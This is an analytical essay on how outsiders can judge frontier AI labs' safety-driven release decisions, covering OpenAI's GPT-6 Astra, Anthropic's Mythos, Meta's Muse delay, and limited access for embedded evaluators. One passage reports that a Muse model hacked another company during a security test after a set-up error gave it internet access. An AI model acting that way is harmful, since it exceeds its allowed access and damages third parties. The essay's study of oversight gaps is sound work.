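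In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he doesn't say in that passage how much any particular decision cost. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he argues, circumstances dictate its decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Estimating how many sales Anthropic turned away, and whether it could have served those customers, would help settle whether it accepted such a cost with Mythos.

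The loss from Anthropic's training delay in November is easier to see, although the delay wasn't a release decision. Mathur reports that Amodei considered the six-week loss substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up about half of it. Amodei also said that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, which makes it less likely that alarming new evidence changed somebody's mind.

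Meta's case is the least well documented. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. The delay supported that argument by suggesting that companies can be careful without an agreement, so he had a reason to publicise it, whatever had caused it.

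A month earlier, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model hacked another company during a security test. According to KTVU, Meta blamed a mistake in the test's set-up that gave the model access to the internet. The incident may have led to the delay, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. If Zuckerberg can replace anyone at Meta who refuses an order, he is close to being the company's only decider. In that case, to affect a release decision, an incentive would have to change his mind or the information he receives.

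| Decision | Who announced it | Known approvers | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | "OpenAI leadership", after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | Weeks of delayed work, computing power for monitoring, and wider sales of the cyber functions |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, with Jain as spokesperson | None by name | An October launch and any extra sales before GPT-6.2 Astra |
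| Restricted release of Mythos | Anthropic | None by name | Sales to customers outside the selected group, if it could have served them |
| Delay of a Muse model | Zuckerberg spoke about it | None by name, though Zuckerberg defended the delay | Some time, and any sales lost in the meantime |

The person who announces a decision may not be the one whose consent decided it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "safety has to become our top priority", according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. His appearance and Jain's show only whom OpenAI chose to send, so an outsider can't infer from them that Brockman approved GPT-6 Astra or that Jain blocked GPT-6.1 Astra.

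### What outcomes cannot show about internal bargaining

Companies publish few internal votes or recommendations. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that AI companies keep discretion at important decision points, which limits outside scrutiny, and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but told the Science Media Centre that outsiders needed a way to find out how OpenAI had made it.

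The cases that become public are also a biased sample. A company has much more reason to announce that it stopped a release for safety than that it went ahead over an objection. Suppose safety staff object to ten releases, and the company stops two, narrows three and launches five unchanged. Outsiders who hear only about the two it stopped will think that objections always succeed.

Comparing two decisions at the same company doesn't isolate the effect of one incentive. Between launching GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, OpenAI gained a strong product to fall back on and disclosed more incidents, and the new model produced different test results. Any of these could have changed the decision. Even an outsider who knew that public pressure had reached the chief executive would struggle to tell whether he would have launched the model without it.

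The date of an announcement can mislead too. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced its training delay 11 days later. It had planned to start the training in November, so it may have decided on the delay before the listing. The announcement date alone doesn't show whether the prospect of a listing, or the new shareholders, affected the decision.

Outside evaluators may eventually fill some of these gaps. In November OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations work as "embedded assessors". The assessors have much less access than Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards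 yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

The first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, not on how executives decide to release them. An assessor might still hear about a release dispute from staff. Apollo Research, one of the four groups, can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an employee told Apollo that a safety lead had refused to approve a model and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm the claim, but it would need other evidence to report the safety lead's refusal.
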